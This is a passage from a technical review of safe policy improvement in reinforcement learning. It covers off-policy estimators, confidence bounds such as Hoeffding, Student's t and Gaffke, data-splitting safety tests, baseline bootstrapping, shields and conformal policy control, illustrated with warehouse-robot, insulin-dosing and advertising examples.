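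In Jiang and Li's tests, the doubly robust estimator was usually more accurate than importance sampling. They also used both methods to decide whether to replace a random policy on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With mostly good candidates, the doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements, because importance sampling could not support any candidate that differed much from the random policy. With candidates trained to do as badly as possible, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling when both used 5,000 episodes and equally cautious margins.

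### Accepting some bias

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps a single huge weight from pushing the estimate far outside the range of the recorded scores, but it makes the estimate biased. With one recorded episode the weight cancels, so the estimate is the recorded score, which describes the behaviour policy. As more episodes are added, the estimate shifts towards the candidate's expected score.

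Thomas and Brunskill applied the same division to the doubly robust estimator. In three small simulated tasks, this weighted version always had the lowest error of the methods that use importance weights throughout. A model alone did even better when it was accurate, but when it could not represent the task correctly, its error stopped falling as data increased. Their final method, MAGIC, uses importance weights for the early steps of an episode and the model for the rest, and chooses the mixture with the lowest estimated error.

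These methods give good best guesses but are less suited to safety checks. If the current policy is safe and the candidate is unsafe, an estimate biased towards the current policy's performance overstates the candidate's safety. The usual guaranteed bounds also don't apply, because they assume unbiased estimates.

### Three lower bounds

An unbiased estimate can still be far off for the one data set the owner has, so the algorithm subtracts a margin. Let X̄ be the average of the n per-episode estimates and μ the candidate's true expected score. If the estimates are independent and lie between 0 and a known limit b, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

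$$\mu \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This margin is the same whether the estimates are all alike or wildly scattered. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil makes the same assumptions but also uses the sample variance V:

$$\mu \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Its advantage is that b is divided by roughly n instead of the square root of n, so a large b matters much less once there are many episodes. Student's t bound drops b altogether:

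$$\mu \ge \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and large n. The bound assumes that X̄ follows a normal distribution, so any algorithm that uses the bound is quasi-Seldonian.

With plain importance sampling, the error from that assumption tends to be conservative. A few rare episodes have enormous weights and supply much of the average, so a sample that misses them gives an average, and usually a lower bound, that is too low. An upper bound on collisions computed from weighted collision counts would also be too low, which is dangerous because it would understate how often collisions happen.

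### How the need for data grows

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the owner wants a margin of 0.1, so that a candidate whose true score is 0.9 has a fair chance of passing. If the recorded episodes come from the candidate itself, every weight is 1 and b is 1. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality then needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 150$$

Suppose the episodes come from the behaviour policy that goes half the time, the candidate goes 90% of the time, and there are ten crossings. The largest possible weight is 1.8^10, or about 357. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of b, so the same bound requires about 357² × 150, or 19 million. At one hour per episode, that is nearly 2,200 years of driving.

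The largest weight is a worst case, but the typical spread also grows exponentially. Under the behaviour policy, the average of the squared ratio at one crossing is

$$0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$$

The choices at different crossings are independent here, so the mean squared weight over L crossings is 1.64 to the power L. The table gives the number of episodes needed for a margin of 0.1, assuming for simplicity that every episode scores 1 and only the weights vary.

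| Crossings | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 12 | 53,000 | 11,000 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 19 million | 160,000 | 38,000 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 20,000 | 2.4 trillion | 33 million | 5.4 million |

A better bound greatly reduces the number of episodes needed at ten or twenty crossings. But that number still grows exponentially, and even the t bound needs 1.64 times as many episodes for each extra crossing. At a hundred crossings the mean squared weight is about 3 × 10^21, so no warehouse will ever record enough episodes.

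The amount of data needed depends on how often and how much the two policies differ. Steps where they give the same probabilities have a ratio of 1 and leave the weight unchanged, so a shift with thousands of steps needs no more data than the ten-crossing case if the candidate differs at only ten of them. Smaller differences also reduce the data needed. If the candidate in that case goes 60% of the time instead of 90%, the mean squared weight over ten crossings is only 1.5, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 5,700 episodes. Importance sampling is a reasonable way to judge modest changes to an existing policy, but it cannot support a radically new one over a long episode.

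A model helps less with this than the two-crossing table suggests. There, the same action always earned the same reward, so the only luck was in which actions the robot chose, and a good model removes that kind. It cannot predict whether another robot's wheel will slip. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate from one episode, for tasks where the reward comes at the end and nothing is known about the structure of the environment:

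$$\sum_{t=0}^{L} \mathbf{E}\big[\rho_{0:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big]$$

V(s) is the true expected score from state s onwards, and the final state includes the outcome of the episode. The limit still includes the squared weights. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit exactly if its predictions are perfect. For example, if each ten-crossing episode has a 5% chance of ending in a collision, whatever the robot does, the variance even with a perfect model is 141 times what it would be if the candidate policy had controlled the robot in the recorded episodes.

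Reliable knowledge about the environment can lower the limit, for example if different histories lead to the same state and the future depends only on that state. The owner then has to trust that knowledge, and an error in it could make the estimate wrong in a way no confidence bound accounts for.

### Cutting off large estimates

In practice, the largest possible weight is often far beyond anything that occurs. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 mountain car episodes of 20 steps in their 2015 experiments. The largest weighted return they saw was about 316, whereas the theoretical maximum was over a billion. They removed the dependence on that maximum by replacing every estimate X above a chosen threshold c with c itself:

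$$Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$$

Y is never larger than X, so any valid lower bound on the mean of Y is also a valid lower bound on the mean of X. The empirical Bernstein inequality applies to the Y values with c in place of b. The original estimates must not be negative but need no known upper limit. The full theorem also allows a different threshold for each episode, which is useful if several behaviour policies collected the data.

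The returns in this test were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. These are the lower bounds at 95% confidence:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein with truncation | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Anderson's 1969 bound uses the whole distribution of the sample and depends on the largest value observed instead of the largest possible value. The version used in this test requires all episodes to come from the same behaviour policy. Even with truncation, a more realistic test on choosing advertisements took about 2 million episodes to show that a new policy was better than the old one.

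The best threshold for the mountain car data was around 100. A much lower one would have lowered the average too much, and a much higher one would have made the margin too wide. The theorem requires the threshold to be fixed before anyone looks at the estimates used to compute the bound. Trying many thresholds on those estimates and keeping the one with the highest lower bound would break this rule. The chosen threshold would be high when the sample happened to contain many large estimates and low when it did not, so chance would inflate the bound each time. This is the same mistake as checking ten candidates at 5% each and keeping the best. Thomas and colleagues used a twentieth of the episodes to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound.

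Zorzi and colleagues use the same truncated bound for ad hoc teamwork and set the thresholds by hand. This is valid if they chose the values without looking at the estimates from the test episodes.

### Raising small estimates

The argument for truncation does not justify raising low estimates, because that can raise the mean, and a lower bound on the raised mean may be above the true mean. Plain importance sampling never produces a negative estimate from a non-negative score, so there is no reason to raise its estimates. But the doubly robust estimator can produce very negative estimates, such as the −4.68 above.

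Suppose that, in the ten-crossing example, a robot that goes at all ten crossings always collides, perhaps because its brakes overheat, and that every other episode is safe. The candidate goes at all ten in 35% of its episodes, so its true score is 0.65. If the model does not account for this danger and predicts a score of 1 in every state, each recorded episode with at least one wait gives a doubly robust estimate of exactly 1, while an episode with ten "go" actions gives 1 + 357 × (0 − 1) = −356. Such an episode occurs once in 1,024 recordings, and the estimates average 0.65, the true score.

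With 500 recorded episodes, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains ten "go" actions. In that case, all 500 estimates are 1, the sample variance is zero, and Student's t bound is 1. The candidate passes any threshold, even though it crashes in a third of its episodes. So the t bound, which tends to be conservative with importance sampling, can badly overstate the policy's performance when used with a doubly robust estimate built on an optimistic model.

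The truncated bound avoids this mistake, but it requires nonnegative estimates, so the algorithm has to add a constant to every estimate and subtract it from the bound at the end. Here the constant must be at least 356 to offset the most negative possible estimate. If the threshold c is high enough that none of the shifted estimates are truncated, the bound after 500 collision-free episodes is about −5, and the algorithm finds no solution.

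Because true scores lie between 0 and 1, one might instead limit each estimate to that range. The −356 would become 0, and the average would be 0.999 instead of 0.65. That is above even the 0.99 threshold, so more data would make the algorithm more likely to pass the candidate wrongly. With 50,000 episodes, it would almost always do so, even with Hoeffding's inequality.

Zorzi and colleagues set upper and lower limits on their estimates in two of their three experiments to reduce the variance. How much harm this can do depends on which quantity is limited. Limiting the model's predictions is harmless, since the doubly robust estimator is unbiased with any predictions. Raising the final lower bound to the lowest possible true score is also harmless. But applying the lower limit to each episode's estimate invalidates the guarantee.

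### Tighter bounds

Part of the data requirement comes from the bounds rather than the problem itself, and statisticians have recently made a lot of progress on that part. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) presented an interval that assumes only a known range and is about as narrow as Student's t. Learned-Miller and Thomas could not prove that it always works, though Norbert Gaffke had conjectured in 2005 that the underlying test is valid.

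To get a lower bound, this method adds a zero to the list of n estimates. It then gives the n + 1 numbers random weights that sum to one, with every combination of weights equally likely, and computes the weighted average. It repeats this many times with new random weights. The lower bound at δ = 0.05 is the value that 5% of these averages fall below. The estimates must not be negative, but the lower bound does not depend on how large they could have been, so the method is well suited to importance weights.

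While Gaffke's conjecture was open, My Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller published a family of bounds with guaranteed coverage, one of which is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples Erratum* (Phan, 2021) corrected a faulty proof in their paper.

The faulty step was in the proof of a true lemma about F(x), the probability that a score is at most x. The lemma is that if X is a random score, F(X) is at most y with probability no greater than y. The original proof took z to be the upper end of the scores where F is at most y, and assumed that F(z) is also at most y. This can fail if F jumps at z, as it does for a yes-or-no score. If the score is 0 in 5% of episodes and 1 in the rest, F is 0.05 for scores from 0 up to 1, where it jumps to 1. For y = 0.5, z is therefore 1, and F(z) is 1, which is greater than y. The new proof generates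 the score from a uniform random number and shows that F(X) is at least that number.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have proved Gaffke's conjecture. It also reports that the interval becomes as narrow as the normal one for large samples. For yes-or-no data, the interval is the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method. For the earlier 20 episodes without a collision, the exact limit on the collision rate is 14%, about half of what Hoeffding's inequality gave. Getting the limit below the owner's 1% takes 299 episodes without a collision.

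Gaffke's bound weakens the practical case for quasi-Seldonian algorithms. When the estimates are non-negative and come from a single behaviour policy, an algorithm could use the bound instead of the t-test and have a real guarantee. With enough data, it would need about as many episodes as the t-test, but reaching that point may take a lot of data because importance sampling produces highly uneven estimates.

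*Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) shows that some other valid method is never worse than Gaffke's interval and sometimes better. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) describes Gaffke's interval as the previous state of the art in practice and proposes a new one based on a betting strategy. The new interval does not require independent data, only that each value has the same expected value given all the earlier ones. That could suit an owner who adjusts the behaviour policy as the data come in, because importance-weighted scores keep the same expected value through such changes.

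People who cannot collect enough data for a guarantee often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded episodes, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that the guaranteed bounds of the time needed too much data for fields like robotics. The bootstrap is only approximate, and it cannot account for events missing from the data. If all 500 estimates are 1, every new sample also consists of ones, so the bootstrap shows no variation.

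Researchers in reinforcement learning often compare algorithms by the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. They usually compute its confidence interval with a bootstrap that has no guaranteed coverage. *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean* (Burushkina and Thomas, 2026) derives intervals with guaranteed coverage, which makes published comparisons more trustworthy. However, the interquartile mean is a poor choice for a safety constraint on rare events, because it can discard all of them. Fast collides in 5% of its episodes, all of which fall in a discarded quarter, so its interquartile collision rate is zero.

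None of these bounds makes the importance weights less variable. In *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove a limit on how precise any off-policy estimate can be in the worst case, and they transform the weights smoothly so that large errors become about as rare as under a normal distribution. Like truncation, this reduces variance but adds some bias, so a safety test that uses transformed weights has to allow for the bias.

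## How the algorithms choose a policy or return none

The bounds described so far are valid for a policy chosen before looking at the data. A learning algorithm has to find the policy itself, usually using only the recorded episodes. The designs below differ in how they keep that search from invalidating the guarantee.

### One candidate and a separate test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, split the data. A fifth of the episodes go into a search for one candidate policy, and the rest go into a single safety test of that candidate. Their user sets a minimum expected return. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues used the same split in algorithms that accept other constraints. With a desirability score and a threshold d, the steps are:

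```
INPUT  recorded episodes D, threshold d, failure limit δ

1  Split D into D1 (one fifth) and D2 (four fifths).
2  For each policy in the search, use D1 to
      estimate its return, and
      predict the lower bound on its score that D2 will give.
3  If some policies have a predicted bound of at least d,
      candidate ← the one among them with the highest estimated return.
   Otherwise,
      candidate ← the policy with the highest predicted bound.
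4  bound ← lower bound on the candidate's score,
           from D2, with confidence 1 − δ
5  If bound ≥ d, return the candidate.
   Otherwise, return No Solution Found.
```

The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps. D1 determines the candidate, and the episodes in D2 play no part in choosing it. If the candidate is unacceptable, its true score is below d, so it can pass only if the lower bound is above the true score. The chance of that is at most δ whatever D1 contained, so it is also at most δ on average:

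$$\Pr(\text{return an unacceptable policy}) = \mathbf{E}_{D_1}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{candidate unacceptable}\}\,\Pr(\text{bound} \ge d \mid D_1)\big] \le \delta$$

The search can therefore use any method. A bad search makes the algorithm return No Solution Found more often, but it cannot raise the failure rate above δ.

Without the split, the search could find a policy that looks good only on the episodes it searched. Suppose 190 of the 200 recorded episodes have no collision, and each of those 190 contains an exact arrangement of robots that appears nowhere else. The behaviour policy chose between going and waiting there with equal probability. A candidate could copy the behaviour policy except in those 190 arrangements, where it always repeats the recorded action. This doubles 190 of the importance weights from 1 to 2, so the estimated score is 190 × 2 / 200 = 1.9, although no true score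 can exceed 1. Student's t bound is about 1.85, so the candidate easily passes the owner's threshold of 0.99. In new episodes those arrangements almost never recur, so the estimate is close to the behaviour policy's own score of about 0.95, and the candidate fails.

The algorithm tests only one candidate, so the search also has to look for one that is likely to pass. It predicts the bound from the average and spread in D1 and the number of episodes in D2. Thomas and colleagues double the margin in this prediction in their general-purpose version of 2019. Suppose there are 500 episodes, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and d is 0.8. The test on 400 episodes has a margin of about 0.025, so the candidate must average 0.825 on those episodes. The search uses a margin of 0.05 and looks for candidates that average at least 0.85 on D1. Without the doubling, it might settle on a policy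 with a true score of exactly 0.825, which would fail about half the time. The search also tends to pick policies that, by luck, averaged higher on D1 than their true scores.

With few episodes, it can still overfit, choosing a policy with a spectacular predicted return that then fails the test. The 2015 remedy is to search only among mixtures of a new policy π and the current policy π₀:

$$\alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

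The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of D1 and tests each value on it. Mixing also makes the importance weights less extreme. In the ten-crossing example, α = 0.25 turns the policy that goes 90% of the time into the one that goes 60% of the time, which needs far less data.

An owner might want to rerun the algorithm every month as new data come in. The 2015 paper proposes an incremental version for this, and originally put the chance of accepting an unsafe policy at some point in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy in a year of monthly runs could therefore be as high as 60%. It would be at most 46% if the rounds were independent, but they share training data, and Thomas left open whether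 the 46% limit still holds.

The design assumes that the environment does not change between recording the data and using the new policy. It suits large or continuous sets of policies, because the safety test is the same however many policies the search considered. The design's weakness is that it tests only one candidate, chosen using a fifth of the data. If that candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy, even if the runner-up would have passed.

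### A short list tested on all the data

If the owner has only a few policies in mind, the algorithm can test all of them on every episode and make each test stricter:

```
INPUT  recorded episodes D, threshold d, failure limit δ,
       candidates 1 to ℓ, listed without looking at D

1  For each candidate i,
      bound[i] ← lower bound on its score,
                 from D, with confidence 1 − δ/ℓ
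2  passed ← all candidates with bound[i] ≥ d
3  If passed is empty, return No Solution Found.
   Otherwise, return the candidate in passed
      with the highest estimated return.
```

The δ/ℓ comes from the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Let U be the set of unacceptable candidates and μᵢ the true score of candidate i. An unacceptable candidate has μᵢ < d, so it passes only if its bound is above μᵢ. Therefore

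$$\Pr(\text{return an unacceptable policy}) \le \sum_{i \in U} \Pr(\text{bound}_i > \mu_i) \le |U|\,\frac{\delta}{\ell} \le \delta$$

This argument holds even if the errors are dependent, so the candidates can all be tested on the same episodes. It also holds for any rule for choosing among the candidates that pass, including one that uses their estimated returns from the same data.

The extra strictness requires only moderately more episodes. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number needed for a given margin is proportional to ln(ℓ/δ). At δ = 0.05, ten candidates take 1.8 times as many episodes as one, and a thousand take 3.3 times as many. With Student's t, ten candidates take about 2.5 times as many. Splitting the data takes only 1.25 times as many episodes in total to keep the test the same size, but testing the whole list gives every candidate a chance to pass.

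The count ℓ must include every policy the algorithm might return. If an engineer studies the shifts and then writes ten policies to suit them, ℓ should also count every policy the engineer might have written for different data, and that number is unknown.

One method in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) appears to make a milder version of this mistake. It finds a new policy on the training data, forms ten mixtures of it with the old policy, and tests all ten on the same safety data. The method divides δ among the objectives but not among the mixtures, so the proof covers one mixture but not the best of ten. The harm is probably small because such similar policies tend to pass or fail together.

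The algorithm can keep the full δ for each test by testing the mixtures in a fixed order, starting with the one closest to the old policy, and stopping at the first failure. It then returns an unacceptable policy only if the first unacceptable mixture in that order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. However, one unlucky early failure ends the search.

### The 2019 reinforcement learning algorithm

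Thomas and colleagues used a short list of distributions over policies in their 2019 reinforcement learning algorithm. In the insulin simulation, a policy is a dosing formula with two adjustable settings. Each day the system randomly draws a pair of settings from a range that a doctor might choose, and uses that pair all day. The record therefore contains each day's policy p and episode H.

Under a distribution μ, the probability of drawing p and then getting H is μ(p) Pr(H | p). If μ_b is the distribution behind the data and μ_c is a candidate, the importance weight is

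$$\frac{\mu_c(p)\,\Pr(H \mid p)}{\mu_b(p)\,\Pr(H \mid p)} = \frac{\mu_c(p)}{\mu_b(p)}$$

Pr(H | p) contains every action probability and the patient's reactions, and all of it cancels. This leaves one ratio in place of the product over steps, so the weights no longer grow with the length of the episode. If μ_b is uniform over a rectangle of settings and μ_c is uniform over a quarter of it, the weight is 4 for days whose settings fall inside the quarter and 0 for the others, however many decisions a day has. The algorithm also drops the days outside the candidate's range and rescales the rest. In this example, that reduces the estimate to the plain average of the days inside the quarter.

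The candidate must beat the old distribution on the user's chosen measure of undesirable behaviour. The old distribution's true average is also unknown, so the algorithm computes an upper bound for it and a lower bound for each candidate. A candidate passes only if its lower bound is at least as high as the old distribution's upper bound. With ℓ candidates, each constraint needs ℓ + 1 bounds, and each bound may fail with probability δ/(ℓ + 1). In the insulin simulation, which has 27 candidates and δ = 0.05, that probability is 0.0018. Satija and colleagues' test of mixtures treats the old policy's recorded average as exact instead of computing a bound for it.

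Among the distributions that pass every constraint, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest estimated return. It computes its bounds using Student's t-distribution, so it is quasi-Seldonian.

It suits a system with a few adjustable settings and an operator willing to vary them at random. The warehouse owner could randomly choose a top speed and a following distance at the start of each shift. The algorithm could then learn which settings work best, but it could not combine a good decision from one shift with a good decision from another.

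### Keeping to the old policy where data are thin

Baseline bootstrapping combines decisions from different episodes. The algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) first counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If a count is below a minimum, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum. The algorithm then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the process until nothing changes.

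Here is one update at a crossing, with invented figures and a minimum count of 50:

| Action | Times recorded | Estimated value | Old policy | Highest estimate wins | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 400 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 250 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Go | 6 | 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

An ordinary learner would always go, because six episodes happened to end well. Baseline bootstrapping would go 20% of the time, as the old policy did, and would do the same if those episodes had ended badly. A looser variant may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. Laroche and colleagues have no safety guarantee for that variant, although it was even safer than the strict one in their experiments.

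For the strict version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the old policy's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\text{estimated improvement}\big)$$

V_max is the largest possible size of a return, N_min is the minimum count, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If the estimated transition probabilities and rewards for the well-recorded actions are all close enough to their true values, the comparison with the old policy holds for every policy the algorithm is allowed to choose. It therefore holds for the one the algorithm picks as best, so there is no separate safety test.

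The formula's bound is too loose to be useful at realistic counts. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a minimum count of 10, the first term is about 180 times V_max, but no policy can lose more than twice V_max. Reducing that term to a tenth of V_max would take about 33 million recordings of each action in each cell. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) still uses a minimum of 10 in its experiments because that seemed the best compromise. At such settings, the evidence for safety comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

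The method has an advantage in long tasks. Laroche and colleagues point out that importance sampling needs exponentially more data as the horizon grows, while the loss their guarantee permits grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common stand-in for the horizon, if V_max stays fixed. But the theorem assumes a finite number of states, each containing everything that affects what happens next. This assumption fails for a warehouse robot that cannot tell whether its neighbour is reckless. The method also needs an old policy worth keeping, since it copies that policy, including its flaws, wherever data are scarce.

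### Several objectives at once

Baseline bootstrapping protects only the return, so it could accept a policy that causes more collisions if it also makes enough extra deliveries. Satija and colleagues give each objective its own reward signal and require the new policy to do about as well as the old one on all of them. The user also weights the objectives to define what the algorithm maximises. With bad weights, the algorithm can miss a possible improvement, but it still cannot trade a loss on one objective for a gain on another.

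In each state s, the algorithm solves a small linear program:

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{\pi}\ & \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat Q_{\text{weighted}}(s,a) \\ \text{subject to}\ & \sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \varepsilon \\ & \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat A_k(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every objective } k \end{aligned}$$

The first constraint comes from the soft form of baseline bootstrapping. It limits the total change to the policy in each state, weighted by the error bound e(s, a), to at most ε. Because the error bound is large for rarely recorded actions, the policy can change more on well-recorded actions than on rare ones. The estimated advantage Â_k(s, a) is how much better an action is on objective k than the old policy's average in that state. The second constraint uses these estimates to rule out any new policy that is estimated to be worse than the old one on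 any objective. The old policy always satisfies both constraints, so this algorithm can always return a policy.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of every state on every objective falls by no more than

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where v_max is the largest possible value. Extra objectives barely affect this, because their number enters only through the square root of a logarithm. But in their grid experiments, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, 0.1 or 1 when they do not tune it, so the theorem allows losses of 1, 10 or 100 times v_max. The low failure rates they measured with the smaller values of ε are useful evidence, but the theorem does not explain them.

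The method suits someone who wants to improve an acceptable policy without making anything worse. For an absolute limit, such as at most one collision per hundred episodes, Satija and colleagues suggest computing the worst value consistent with the error bounds and returning No Solution Found if that value violates the limit.

### Shields built from recorded data

A shield removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses among the rest. Most shields require a known model of the dangers. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes how to build a shield from recorded data without assuming that the old policy is safe. The user must list the unsafe and target states and know which transitions are possible, but need not know their probabilities.

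The algorithm first computes a confidence interval for every transition probability, using Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. With 1,000 possible transitions and δ = 0.1, each interval can have a 0.0001 probability of missing the true value. The intervals are then about ±0.22 for an action recorded 100 times in a state, and about ±0.022 for one recorded 10,000 times.

The algorithm then computes the chance of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable probabilities inside the intervals:

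$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \min_{p \,\in\, \text{intervals}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')$$

V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. The shield removes every action whose worst-case risk, 1 − Q(s, a), reaches the user's limit. It divides the probability that the old policy gave to the removed actions equally among the remaining ones. Baseline bootstrapping then improves on this shielded policy. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining action is within the risk limit in the true environment.

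That is weaker than a limit on the policy's total risk. Q(s, a) is the risk of taking action a once and then behaving as safely as possible, and the shield ignores risks the robot has already taken. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of a collision, the normal route has none, and the limit is 2%. The shield allows the shortcut every time, so a robot that takes it 50 times in a shift has a 39% chance of at least one collision. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the computation manageable. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger property for a different shield that also works with sets of transition probabilities. That shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for those sets.

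Galesloot and colleagues also assume in their proof that every state has at least one action within the limit. If a state has none, their practical version keeps the least risky action and any that are nearly as low in risk, so the guarantee does not cover that state.

The tests of the shield covered four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs per setting. The largest task was a maze with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. On average, the worst 1% of shielded runs in the maze did better than the full set of unshielded runs at every data size, and the advantage was greatest with little data. In some tasks, the shielded old policy got worse as data increased, because the intervals narrowed and more actions fell under a fixed limit. The shield is most useful when the old policy is dangerous and the user can specify which states to avoid.

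### Blending a new policy with a safe one

Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, combines a safe policy that the user already trusts with an ambitious new one. It caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the safe policy goes at a crossing 10% of the time and the new policy goes 90% of the time. The combined policy goes 10% of the time at β = 0.1, 50% at β = 1, and 90% at β = 9.

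The algorithm uses data from the safe policy to choose β. It reweights the recorded losses to estimate the expected loss of each blend, and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case. It starts at the safe end and raises β as long as every blend so far stays within the user's limit. If it instead looked for the largest β with an acceptable estimate, it might skip past several bad blends and choose one whose estimate was acceptable only by chance.

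To use the blend, the agent can draw an action from the new policy, accept it with a probability that depends on β, and draw again after each rejection. The user can change the risk limit later without retraining either policy.

The guarantee covers only the average loss, so it can require less data than a Seldonian one. When all the weights are 1, the allowance counts the next case as a certain loss. If the record contains no collisions, 99 episodes are then enough for a 1% limit, compared with 299 for a Seldonian guarantee at 95% confidence.

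The method requires bounded losses, a safe policy and known action probabilities for both policies. Prinster and colleagues use it when the agent makes one choice at a time, such as which data point to collect next or which biomolecular sequence to try. In their sequence-design tests, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the agent wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. In a task with many steps, the weights would again multiply over the episode, unless the agent made a single choice at the start, as in the insulin simulation.

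## Simulation experiments with a single learner

The proofs limit how often an algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. They don't establish how often it returns a policy at all, or how much harm a false assumption does in practice, such as the assumption that averages are normally distributed. Most of the evidence on these points comes from simulators, which can generate hundreds of data sets for the same problem. Researchers can then run each returned policy long enough to measure its true score.

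### Choosing advertisements

The first tests on a commercial problem came from Adobe, whose software decides which advertisement each visitor to a website sees. Such software usually shows the advertisement that the visitor is most likely to click now. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues instead studied policies for maximizing total clicks over an episode of 20 successive advertisements. They built a simulator using data from a Fortune 50 company's website, in which 31 numbers describe each visitor and the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode, so more than nine episodes in ten had no click. A new policy from one of Adobe's own learning algorithms averaged 0.086.

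The experiment measured how many episodes from the old policy were needed to show that the new one was better. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality never gave a lower bound above −22. The truncated empirical Bernstein bound reached 0.077 after 2 million episodes, just above the old policy's score. Thomas and colleagues thought such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching, so they generated another 3 million episodes, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They considered these amounts of data realistic because the real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day. A warehouse recording one-hour episodes around the clock would need 228 years to collect 2 million.

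Thomas and colleagues then tested their split-data algorithm, which has to find its own policy, on the mountain car problem, a small grid and a similar advertising simulator built from another company's data. The returned policy had to do at least as well as the initial one, with δ = 0.05. On mountain car, the truncated bound produced improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the algorithm searched only mixtures with the initial policy. The t-test needed less data than the truncated bound, and the bootstrap needed the least, sometimes only 50 episodes. The advertising runs covered about 3,000 episodes, far fewer than the 2 million in the first experiment. One likely reason is that the algorithm could look for a policy much better than the initial one, and a large improvement is easier to prove than a gain of 12%.

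The incremental version, rerun as new episodes came in, never accepted an unacceptable policy in 100 runs on the grid or 10 runs on advertising. On mountain car, its failure rate was below 0.6%. The advertising result is weak evidence, because an algorithm that failed in a fifth of runs would still have an 11% chance of no failures in ten. The paper also gives no failure rate for an algorithm without a safety test, so the tasks may have been easy. This version also reuses old test episodes in later tests, after they have influenced which policy is tested, so the proof covers only the period up to the first change of policy.

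Thomas and colleagues tested the bounds separately on artificial scores with a long upper tail like the one that importance weighting produces. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, from 20 to 2,000 scores, the truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate started well below 5% and rose toward it as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%.

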